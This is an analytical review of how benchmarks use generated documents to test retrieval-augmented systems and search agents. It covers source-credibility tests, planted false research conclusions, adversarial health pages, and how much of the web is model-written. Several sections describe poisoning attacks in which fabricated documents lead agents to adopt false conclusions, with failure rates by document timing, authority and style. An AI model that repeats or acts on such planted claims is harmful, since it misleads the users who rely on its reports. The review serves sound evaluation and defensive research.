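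The bad documents are easy to recognise. One page from an untrustworthy source begins, "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game", and a false one describes Debussy as a seventeenth-century composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. The researchers call some of the signs of low credibility "almost caricatural". An agent that relies on such pages would probably rely on subtler ones too, but one that rejects them would not necessarily reject a well-written false page.

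### Imitations of named sources

The SMeL Test measures whether models prefer reliable sources when they can see where each document comes from. GPT-4o wrote documents describing 600 invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and an unknown, conspiratorial author. Each document has a matching web address, except those by the unknown author, which have a label instead. In one pair of documents, an encyclopedia entry gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls $9.5 billion.

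In all three tasks, the prompt includes an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. In the first, the model receives only an unreliable document and should decline to answer. In the second, it receives a reliable and an unreliable document that contradict each other. In the third, it has to write a summary from two such documents. The table gives error rates with fan fiction as the unreliable source and, in the second and third tasks, Britannica as the reliable one.

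| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

o3 nearly always chose Britannica over fan fiction when it had both, but when it had only the fan fiction, it almost always repeated the story's figure. A benchmark that always includes a reliable source would not detect this failure.

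As a check on the generated documents, Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. A model inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Error rates were higher than the average on generated documents (28.8% against 20.3% for GPT-4o). Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that two real news articles are harder to tell apart by style than, say, a newspaper report and a 4chan post.

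Among the generated documents, the pair most similar to the real articles is the New York Times against the unknown author. On that pair, error rates were 16.8% for GPT-4o, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the real articles, they were 28.8%, 24.0% and 43.1%. The generated test was therefore easier for GPT-4o and Gemini, but not for Llama. Nearly all of Gemini's errors on the real articles were "I don't know" answers, which it gave 22% of the time. Gemini could identify Reuters as more trustworthy, but often didn't use that to choose an answer.

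Models sometimes suspected that the facts in the SMeL Test were fictional. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that a model might react the same way to real events that happened after its training ended.

### False conclusions in research reports

The other three tests mostly require short answers. Zhu and colleagues tested deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, their system MisKnow-Agent invents a false conclusion and has DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents supporting it. One set of documents claims that a chemistry program called Gaussian 23 has a new feature for electric fields and that 92% of research groups in the area have already adopted it.

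The researchers planned 60 documents for each of 100 tasks, covering four styles and three levels of institutional authority. Of these 6,000 documents, 5,933 passed the checks. Five models with web search had to agree that a document's central claim was false, and people removed poor documents. The researchers also compared all 100 false conclusions with authoritative sources.

The tests covered two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No report failed without planted documents. The average failure rate rose to 54.7% with one planted document and 61.0% with three. Further documents made no consistent difference. DeepSeek-V4 Pro also judged the reports, and agreed with people on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

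The 0% is expected, since an agent is unlikely to come up with a nonexistent software feature by itself. It confirms that the planted documents caused the failures, but not that the reports were otherwise accurate.

Search rank hardly affected the rate, which was 66.2% with the planted documents at the top of the results and 64.5% with them at the bottom. This counts against the idea that top position explains the drop in the Synthetic Web, although the agents and tasks were different. Timing mattered much more. Documents that appeared in the first search led to a false conclusion in 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% for documents added to the last search before the report. Later research evidently gave the agents some chance to discard a false claim.

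The next table shows the effects of authority and style. Google's Gemini Deep Research received the documents as uploaded files, because the researchers couldn't alter its search results.

| Authority and style | Requested length in words | Average of the six open combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, research paper | 1,200–2,000 | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium, research paper | 1,200–2,000 | 57.7% | 46% |
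| Low, research paper | 1,200–2,000 | 46.2% | 8% |
| High, blog | 700–1,100 | 53.0% | 41% |
| High, news article | 450–800 | 44.0% | 34% |
| High, social media post | 120–300 | 37.5% | 28% |

The comparison of authority levels is well controlled, because the prompt kept the writing quality the same and varied only the apparent publisher. The comparison of styles is weaker. Zhu and colleagues conclude that looking like a research paper makes a document more persuasive, but persuasiveness also rose with length across all the styles, perhaps because longer documents have room for more invented detail.

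### Addresses that look invented

The generation prompt for MisKnow-Agent requires a web address that is "obviously synthetic on inspection" but has the format of a normal one. Other instructions conflict with this. They call for realistic university and journal addresses for high-authority sources, and suggest pages on real platforms such as Reddit and Substack for low-authority ones. The addresses could therefore range from plausible to plainly fake.

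An agent has good reason to distrust a page whose publisher doesn't seem to exist. It should look for confirmation elsewhere and leave the claim out if it finds none. This is a real skill, and lookalike addresses also occur on the web. But a search engine has to visit a page before it can list it, so a result with an impossible address suggests a test or a faulty search tool. An agent that rejected a document because of such an address would only have recognised the test, as some models can when asked. Its score would overstate its resistance to the same false claims on a working website.

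Artificial addresses probably don't explain the effect of authority, because agents believed the low-authority documents least, and the addresses suggested for those documents were on real platforms. Testing the same documents with several kinds of address would show how much the addresses matter.

They also complicate one of the study's conclusions. Zhu and colleagues stress that models recognised every document as misleading when asked, yet often adopted its conclusion during research. But the study kept only documents that every checking model had judged misleading, so this recognition isn't a separate finding. The checking models were also told to be suspicious of addresses and to give no weight to obvious placeholders, while the research agents were not. A general instruction to verify evidence lowered DeerFlow's rates from 60–76% to 37–57%. Missing instructions therefore explain some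 of the gap between recognising and adopting misleading claims, but probably not all of it.

### Harmful health pages by people and by models

Unlike these tests, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) compares false documents written by people with generated ones on the same questions, all about health. The researchers used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, with web pages that human assessors had already judged helpful or harmful, and added harmful documents that models had produced in six ways. The table shows how often a reader gave the medically correct answer after seeing one document.

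| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful, human-written | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, human-written | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Harmful page, rewritten by a model | 60.7% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Harmful page, paraphrased by a model | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
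| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| Generated, with harmful pages on other questions as examples | 20.5% | 25.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| Generated, with harmful pages on the same question as examples | 6.1% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
| Generated from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

Pages rewritten by a language model misled both models tested less than the human-written originals did, while documents written from scratch by a language model misled them far more. If the tested models simply trusted text by language models, the rewrites should have misled them at least as much as the originals did. How a language model produces a document evidently matters more than whether one produced it.

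Documents written from scratch may mislead more because they fit the question closely and answer it directly. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute the effect to fluent, confident writing that doesn't have to follow an existing page. They don't establish why rewriting made harmful pages less persuasive, but the model may have toned down the false claims.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched because the general health set has 175 human-written harmful pages but 229 documents of each generated kind, so some questions count for more in one average than in another. With only 27 questions, the averages are also less certain than the number of documents suggests. Still, the gap between 37.7% and 4.4% is probably too large for these problems to explain. A benchmark that used only documents generated from scratch would greatly overstate how badly GPT-4.1 handles the harmful pages that people wrote.

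Accuracy rose sharply when a helpful page appeared alongside the harmful one. When the documents were written from scratch and the question hinted at the right answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions rose from 1.7% to 39.1% with the helpful page first and 45.0% with it second. When eight of ten passages were helpful, accuracy was close to 100%.

In another experiment, a reranker chose the ten best passages from all the documents. GPT-4.1 then answered only 13.0% of the general health questions correctly, and 94% of the chosen passages were generated. But generated documents already made up 77% of that collection. Few real searches would start from such a mixture, so the 13.0% doesn't show how well the model would do with an ordinary search engine.

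### How often agents fail on the live web

The probability that an agent adopts a false claim is the probability that a search returns a misleading document times the probability that the agent adopts the claim once it has the document. Simulations mostly fix the first probability and measure the second. For example, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), a study of manipulated web pages, explicitly assumes that every targeted search returns at least one manipulated page.

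Zhu and colleagues measured how often a system retrieved a planted document and how often it then adopted the false conclusion. WebThinker, running on a model called Intern-S1-Pro, retrieved a planted document in 72.0% of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55.0% of all tasks. With the same model, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 76.0% of all tasks, mainly because it retrieved a planted document more often (94.0%). Neither retrieval rate applies to the web, because the researchers had the documents written for these tasks and asked for text that search tools would find easily.

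Suppose an agent adopts the claim in 60% of the cases where it finds a misleading document. If it finds one in 1% of its real tasks, 0.6% of its reports will contain a false conclusion of this kind. If it finds one in 20%, the figure will be 12%, even though the test result is the same.

The 60% could also be different on the web. A planted claim usually appears in only a few documents, so an agent that looks for confirmation will find none. A popular false claim may appear on hundreds of sites, but there may also be pages that debunk it. The lack of repetition makes the test too easy and the lack of debunking pages makes it too hard, and the simulations don't show which matters more.

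Comparisons within a test are more reliable, provided the researchers change one thing at a time. The finding that apparent authority affects deep research agents doesn't depend on how common false research papers are. The size of the effect might change with real web addresses, but its direction was the same in two open systems and Gemini.

Such failures also happen outside simulations. Ahdritz and Kleiman recall that Google's AI Overviews, soon after their full release, advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, apparently because the model treated Reddit jokes and satirical articles from The Onion as fact. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents on 300 generated cases, also includes two experiments outside its simulation. A later version of the paper presents them as evidence that unreliable search results cause failures in practice. These few incidents don't show how often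 such failures happen. To measure that, researchers would have to sample ordinary searches, check the pages they returned and count the false claims that reached the answers.

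## Generated tests compared with real users and human-written tests

Developers test a RAG system to predict how well it will work for real users, or at least which of several versions will work best. To check whether generated tests can predict this, researchers have run the same systems on generated and human-written material. Systems usually scored better on the generated questions, which sometimes favoured the wrong system. These studies mostly varied the questions or whole test items rather than the documents, so their results apply to generated documents only by analogy. A document also isn't unrealistic just because a model wrote it, since searches now routinely return generated text.

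### Students' questions in Warsaw

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about timetables, scholarships and forms at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions based on the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions that had recently come up in their studies. One generated question was a full sentence about the administrative requirements for next semester's registration, while a student would write "Timetable?" The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8.

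The generated questions drew on 165 sources and the students' questions on only 53. Part of this gap arises because the generated set was larger. Only 165 of the students' questions had an answer in a particular source, and a larger set is more likely to include rarely used sources. Concentration is better evidence of a difference, since each set's top three sources accounted for 44.4% of those 165 student questions but only 15.1% of the generated ones. The other 157 student questions needed personal or live information, or were too vague to match to one source. The generated set contained no such questions, so it couldn't test whether the chatbot declines when it should.

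The table shows how often each retriever placed the right source among its top five results. ChromaDB and Qdrant are two databases for storing embeddings.

| Retriever | Generated questions | Students' questions | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
| Embeddings, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| Embeddings and word matching, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |

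A developer who relied on the generated questions would choose the slowest retriever, although word matching did not improve results on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is only three questions, so it is safer to say that the three retrievers did equally well. The slowest took eight times as long as the fastest, partly because of the database. Within Qdrant, adding word matching made a search take 1.7 times as long.

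A system that returned the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, the same as the best retriever, and 23.3% on the generated questions. When most people want the same few pages, a retriever's score is therefore a poor measure of how well it searches.

The students answered a survey before the chatbot's launch, and people may write less in a survey than when they want an answer. The generated questions also came from one tool with its default settings, and a developer could have asked for shorter ones.

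### Search logs from a Danish encyclopedia

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied how often the Danish National Encyclopedia's RAG system needs a language model's help before it searches. The encyclopedia has about 240,000 articles, and the system declines to answer when a search finds nothing. The study compared five methods on 1,000 real queries from the encyclopedia's search logs and three sets of 1,000 generated queries. In HyDE, the slowest of the five, a model writes a hypothetical answer to the query and the retriever looks for articles similar to it.

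A search that combined embeddings with word matching found sources for 72.2% of the real queries without a model's help, and the remaining 27.8% needed it. Hussain and Nielbo estimate from the generated queries that over 90% would need help, but the two figures don't appear to be based on the same standard. With a model's help, searches found sources for 93–95% of the generated queries. On the generated set made of keyword phrases, the combined search was 32.9 percentage points behind HyDE, so it must have found sources for roughly 60%. By the standard used for the real queries, about 40% of that set would have needed help.

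The generated queries still exaggerated how much a model helps. HyDE led the combined search by 32.9 points on the generated keyword phrases but by only 14.2 points on real queries. Hussain and Nielbo therefore suggest starting with the search that needs the least computation and using a model only when that search finds nothing. Compared with always using HyDE, this cut response times by 31.8% and raised the average answer score by 0.14 on a five-point scale.

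The two studies had opposite results for word matching on short real queries. In Warsaw, word matching helped with long generated questions but not with short real ones. In Denmark, it worked well for short real queries, because people often typed the name of a topic, such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), and the relevant article uses the same words. A developer therefore needs some queries from the system's own users to correct a generated test, because knowing that real queries are short is not enough.

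### When rankings agree

A generated test can be too easy and still put systems in the right order. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this on two public datasets and two collections of company documents. For each, they had about 100 human-written questions and 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the documents. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau,

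τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so a single disagreement gives (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

The rankings of retriever settings mostly agreed between the generated and human-written questions. Averaged over the datasets, tau was 0.84 for one measure of shared wording in the answers and 0.67 for another, but only 0.08 for a measure of how well the retriever ordered its passages. One passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, whereas the human-written questions often needed several.

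The rankings of readers often disagreed, and tau was negative on some measures. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and reference answers and was also one of the five readers, so the generated test may have favoured its style. The generated questions were also more specific than most of the human-written ones, which makes differences between readers harder to detect.

The agreement on retrievers gives only limited support for generated tests, because the four settings differed mainly in how many passages the reader received (one, five or ten), and more passages generally helped on both kinds of question. Choosing between different kinds of retriever is harder, and the generated questions gave misleading results for that choice in Warsaw. Each ranking also had only four or five systems, so chance could have a large effect on tau.

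### Valid but easier questions

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two human-written reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP requires steps such as counting or subtraction. CondaQA also includes edited versions of each passage, for example with the negation removed, so a model can't do well by giving the same answer every time.

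After many rounds of prompt changes, GPT-4 Turbo often followed the rules. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of its CondaQA questions and 88.7% of its DROP questions valid. The share of valid edits ranged from 65.0% for adding a reasoning step to a DROP question to 98.2% for removing a negation.

Sixteen language researchers then judged whether generated or human-written items better followed the guidelines. They preferred the generated paraphrases in CondaQA (32.3% against 19.3%, with the rest ties) but the human-written edits in DROP (34.4% against 18.8%). The other differences were small, and each comparison covered only about 30 items. This is weak evidence that the researchers preferred generated items, but they clearly didn't see those items as worse overall.

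Most of the generated items were easier for models. For CondaQA, the table gives the share of groups in which a model answered correctly for all four versions of the passage. For DROP, it gives the average overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.5% | 44.5% | 61.7% | 83.0% |
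| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 50.9% | 62.8% | 83.9% |
| o3-mini | 40.5% | 47.3% | 75.2% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.9% | 44.1% | 73.2% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 39.5% | 71.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0% | 40.9% | 52.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.9% | 44.5% | 57.1% | 77.9% |

All seven models did much better on the generated version of DROP, and their ranking hardly changed. On CondaQA's groups, Gemini and Llama had the two best scores on the human-written version and the two worst on the generated one. Gill and colleagues found no pattern that explained why these two models had trouble with some of the generated edits.

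Authorship alone may not explain the difference in difficulty. The people who wrote DROP had to produce questions that an older reading model couldn't answer. Gill and colleagues didn't require this of GPT-4 Turbo, and they dropped generated questions on which fewer than two of three people agreed, which may have removed some hard ones.

A newer benchmark shows that generated questions can be made hard. For *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), native Korean speakers wrote 300 questions that require searching the web. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote another 100 from real web pages, and the researchers kept a question only if two other models failed to answer it. Without these measures, the agent's questions had been too easy or badly defined. GPT-5.5 answered 45.7% of the human-written questions correctly, but 26.0% of the generated ones.

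The generated and human-written questions ranked nine models almost identically. Only three of the 36 pairs of models were ordered differently, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.83, though such agreement is less surprising because the models differed widely in ability. A simple classifier could still distinguish the two sets from the text of the questions alone, with an AUROC of 0.89, partly because the generated questions were longer and more often about science. A generated test can therefore be difficult and rank models sensibly even if its questions don't resemble those people write.

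### From questions to documents

In nearly all of these comparisons, the documents were real pages or articles and only the questions were generated. CondaQA is a partial exception, because GPT-4 Turbo also edited the passages. Generated documents may well have some of the same problems as generated questions. For example, a model that writes fuller and more explicit questions than people do may also write documents that state their answers more plainly.

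But generated documents could also lower scores. Clear questions and clear documents that support the right answer make a system's task easier, while clear documents that support a false answer make it harder. In the experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, for example, pages that a language model wrote from scratch misled GPT-4.1 far more than harmful pages by people did. These studies therefore give developers reason to check generated documents against real ones, but developers can't use them to predict how much the generated documents will change a score.

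### How much of the web is generated

Real documents now include model-written text too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that in August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to judge contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages, 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov addresses. It was 11.6% on the sites with the most important links from elsewhere and 27.5% on the least connected ones.

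Their estimate corrects for mistakes by the detectors. In a simple version of this correction, with a single detector,

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a detector flags 25% of pages, wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones and catches 70% of generated ones, the true share of generated pages is (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 31%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated how often the detectors wrongly flag human-written pages from pages archived before 2022, when there was little generated text on the web, and how often they catch generated ones from collections of texts of known origin.

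Their main detector had a false-alarm rate of 4.5% on English-only pages but 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. It detected only about 36% of generated samples in non-English text. The estimates for English-only pages are therefore more reliable than those for the web as a whole.

In a simpler analysis, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of a model's writing in only 10%. They didn't correct for detector errors, and they set their own threshold for flagging pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text. These differences don't obviously explain the gap between 10% and 32.8%, so the 95% interval that Visokay and colleagues give for the whole web, 22.9% to 24.4%, probably understates the uncertainty.

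According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The detector agreed with a commercial detector from the same company on 96% of pages. Since both classified most pages as human-written, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

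Estimates for new pages are closer together. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of a model's writing in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10–15% of all pages give a publication date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a different archive and found that models had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025. Both studies used detectors from the same company, so they could share some errors.

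### Generated pages in search results

Bing evidently didn't filter out most generated pages, though a search engine could in principle do so. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries in 2025 and looked for sites whose text was mostly generated. For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the top ten results came from such a site. These sites made up 13.6% of the sites they could classify, and Bing ranked them only slightly lower than other sites, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

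Their method classifies each site using 15 of its pages, so errors on individual pages matter less. In tests, it wrongly labelled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of mostly generated ones. But it missed every site they generated with several of the newest models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results because the rest had too few suitable pages. The share of queries with a mostly generated site in the top ten was therefore probably higher than 43.8%.

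In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined the sources that chatbots cite, which are closer to what a reader receives in a RAG system. They asked four chatbots 712 real user questions about politics, health and the environment, and could extract the text of 19,154 of the cited sources. A commercial detector classified 16% of these as AI-generated, with shares of 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

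The detector made no mistakes on 400 texts of known origin, half of them human-written. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing generated text, assuming all the articles were generated. If it missed the same proportion of generated texts among the cited sources and flagged no human-written ones, about 23% of the cited sources would be generated.

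### Web pages and test documents

A collection of documents with no generated text would now represent the web poorly, at least for how-to questions. Even DRUID's web evidence may include some generated pages, since the researchers collected it after ChatGPT's release. But the generated documents in a benchmark may differ from the generated pages in search results.

Generated web pages usually serve a different purpose from generated test documents. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertising or selling a service, behind 79.6% of the mostly generated sites in a sample from Common Crawl, compared with 59.9% of the other sites. Benchmark builders often prompt a model to write a document that supports a particular answer to a test question. Site owners want visitors and have no reason to do this. Some commercial pages could still match a how-to query about as closely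 as a test document does. For example, one group of 18 sites with a shared advertising account had published over 290,000 posts, and each site covered a narrow subject such as eggs.

In many benchmarks, the generated documents are also the false ones. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the share of generated text on new websites each month and the rate of factual errors (a correlation of −0.19). With only about three years of monthly samples, they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a reader model that learned from a benchmark to discount generated text would probably reject many accurate web pages.

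The estimates for the web as a whole include human writing that a model only edited. Generated web text also comes from many models and prompts, whereas a benchmark's documents often come from a single model. Even so, Dolezal and colleagues found that generated pages were more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and about twice as positive in tone.

Signs that a language model wrote a text can't be used to tell test documents from web pages, because web pages have them too. He and Govindan found a car-maintenance site where each guide began with a stray formatting marker, almost certainly left over from a model's reply. The signs also change with each generation of models. Their method detected nearly all the sites they had made with the website builder Wix in 2025, but none of the 67 they made with it in September 2026. A benchmark with passages from 2023, such as ConflictQA,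 may therefore resemble older generated web pages more than new ones.

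## How to check that benchmark evidence is realistic

Benchmark makers can check whether generated evidence resembles real documents by measuring features of both, asking people or language models to pick out the generated items, or training a classifier to do so. A document is "real" here if nobody produced it for the test, even if a language model wrote it. Benchmark makers can also check whether the remaining differences distort the score by predicting the answer labels from surface features, rewriting true and false documents in the same way, or comparing how systems rank on generated and real material. Most published examples concern citations, meeting transcripts and course reviews, but benchmark makers can use the same methods on retrieved documents.

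### Comparing measurable features

The simplest check is to collect real documents of the same kind as those in the benchmark, measure features such as length and hedging in both sets, and compare the distributions, as Hagström and colleagues did with DRUID. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) used this check in *HALLMARK* on a benchmark for tools that detect faulty citations. Of its 2,526 citations, 1,490 are faulty. The researchers made most of these by altering real citations or having a language model invent them, but 108 come from published papers.

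Researchers compared artificial citations containing nine types of fault with real citations, looking at title length, number of authors and year. They found no significant difference for six of the types. For the other three, the artificial citations differed from the real ones mainly in the number of authors.

Kim and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the two kinds are alike, because each type had only about 5 to 20 real examples. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For title length, this means finding the length at which the share of shorter titles differs most between the two sets. With n real and m artificial citations, the gap is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about

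1.36 × √[(n + m) / (n × m)].

With 10 real and 40 artificial citations, the threshold for a significant difference is 0.48. If 30% of the real titles and 75% of the artificial ones were under 60 characters, that gap of 0.45 alone would not be significant. To show that the artificial citations resemble the real ones, a benchmark maker has to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then collect enough documents to rule out a larger one.

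This method can also miss features that nobody thought to measure. Only 13% of the citations that Kim and colleagues made by altering real ones had more than one wrong field, compared with 79% of those from published papers. The benchmark therefore overrepresents citations with one wrong field, which are harder for the rule-based checker they developed to detect. It caught 75% of these and all of the citations with several wrong fields.

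*ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) had a similar problem with the generated news articles it used to test methods for linking related sentences across documents. The generated articles were about as subjective as natural ones and only slightly more complex. But four annotators who rated 30 natural articles and their generated counterparts found the generated ones less realistic and less specific.

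Some differences between generated and real documents have little effect. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-5 nano write 10,000 course reviews, each labeled with the topics it covers and the opinion on each topic. They chose each opinion independently, so only 22% of the reviews with several topics expressed the same opinion on all of them, compared with 50% to 72% in three real collections. Making the opinions more consistent helped models trained on these reviews judge sentiment in real ones. The combinations of topics were also less realistic, but correcting them made no difference.

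Real collections also differ from one another, so a benchmark maker needs to measure that difference as a baseline. Aperstein and Apartsin used MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text match, with 1 being a perfect match. Their generated sentences scored 0.23 against real reviews from an online computer science programme. Those real reviews scored 0.63 against a second real collection, so even a realistic generator might not reach 1.

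### Asking people to pick out the generated item

Another method is to show people a real item and a generated one of the same length, in random order, and ask which is generated. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. Because people have to choose one item from each pair, they can't call everything real.

Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, used this method on generated transcripts of business meetings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.7 revised them up to five times while Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to tell them from real ones. For comparison, the study included transcripts that Claude Haiku wrote without such revision. The judges were 24 people who work in meeting transcription.

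People picked out 43 of 54 Haiku transcripts (79.6%) and 213 of 378 revised ones (56.3%). If people guess whenever they don't notice a giveaway, an accuracy of p means that they notice one in a fraction 2p − 1 of the pairs, which is about 59% for the Haiku transcripts and 13% for the revised ones. The revised transcripts were much harder to identify, but people still did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two sets also came from different models, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the revision.

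The judges saw excerpts of 150 to 300 words, while a whole meeting in the dataset averages about 2,900. A weak sign may be hard to notice in an excerpt but obvious over a whole meeting, because a longer text gives more chances to notice it. When people explained their correct choices, they mentioned agendas that speakers spelled out too fully, very little overlapping speech and unusually clean changes of topic.

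### How many judgments are enough

The number of judgments needed depends on how small an effect the benchmark maker wants to detect. For a two-sided test against guessing, it is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²,

where p is the judges' true accuracy. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Kim and colleagues use the same conventions.

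For an accuracy of 56.3%, the numerator is (0.980 + 0.417)² ≈ 1.95 and the denominator is 0.063² ≈ 0.0040, which gives 492 judgments. For an accuracy of 79.6%, about 20 judgments are enough. With 378 judgments, Porada and colleagues had only about a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the size they found.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but some people are consistently better at this than others. If each person makes k judgments and the correlation between them is r, the number required grows by a factor of

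1 + (k − 1) × r.

Each person in the study judged about 16 pairs with revised transcripts. The correlation between judgments by the same person is unknown, but if it were 0.05, the number of judgments required would rise by a factor of 1.75, from 492 to 861. The same correction would raise the study's p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from 50% if people were only guessing, from 0.016 to about 0.06. The researchers call their own test naive. The same number of judgments would give a firmer result if they came from more people, each judging fewer pairs.

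Showing that people can't tell the difference takes more judgments than showing that they can spot an obvious fake. Suppose a benchmark maker wants to show that accuracy is between 45% and 55%. If people really are guessing, an 80% chance of success requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 856

independent judgments. A range of 40% to 60% would require 214.

### How AvalancheBench searches for artifacts

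Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AvalancheBench*, use paired comparisons to improve their documents while they are still making them. Their benchmark tests AI agents on business questions about three fictional companies, using generated customer reviews, advertising images and support documents. They look for artifacts that reveal a generated item's origin as follows:

1. They sample generated items and pair each with one that a person made, such as a real shop review.
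2. They put each pair in random order.
3. An expert in the field says which item is generated.
4. They combine the judgments and change how they generate the items.
5. They repeat this until the experts' accuracy is close to chance.

Experts separately check that each sampled item matches the facts it is meant to convey. For a review, they check that the text identifies the right product and type of customer. A benchmark needs this check as well as the one for realism, because a change that makes a review messier and more natural could also make the product impossible to identify.

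The procedure doesn't specify how many pairs to use or how close to chance the experts' results must be. With a small sample, the documents can pass by luck. Suppose experts can pick out the generated item 65% of the time, and the researchers stop as soon as the experts get 11 or fewer of 20 pairs right. Each round has a 24% chance of meeting that rule, so even if the documents never improve, there is about a 66% chance that the researchers will stop within four rounds. A final test with new items and new experts would guard against this.

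Comparing items in pairs also can't show whether the collection as a whole is realistic. Kłeczek and colleagues have experts check the kinds of data and questions, but not how often each kind of item occurs, because they think a good system should cope with any mixture. But the mixture can affect scores. In their support data, 16% of tickets refer to the wrong document, and an agent that relies on these references would score higher if the rate were 2%.

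The choice of experts also matters. A support specialist may know what a real manual contains but not how language models write, and familiarity with such writing made a large difference in the experiment by Russell and colleagues.

### Asking a language model

A model judge can replace human judges and check thousands of items cheaply. Aperstein and Apartsin gave a model 30 real and 30 generated course reviews, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or generated. After each round, another model used the judge's explanations to rewrite the generation prompt. The judge's accuracy over three rounds was 52%, 43% and 43%, so it apparently couldn't tell real reviews from generated ones.

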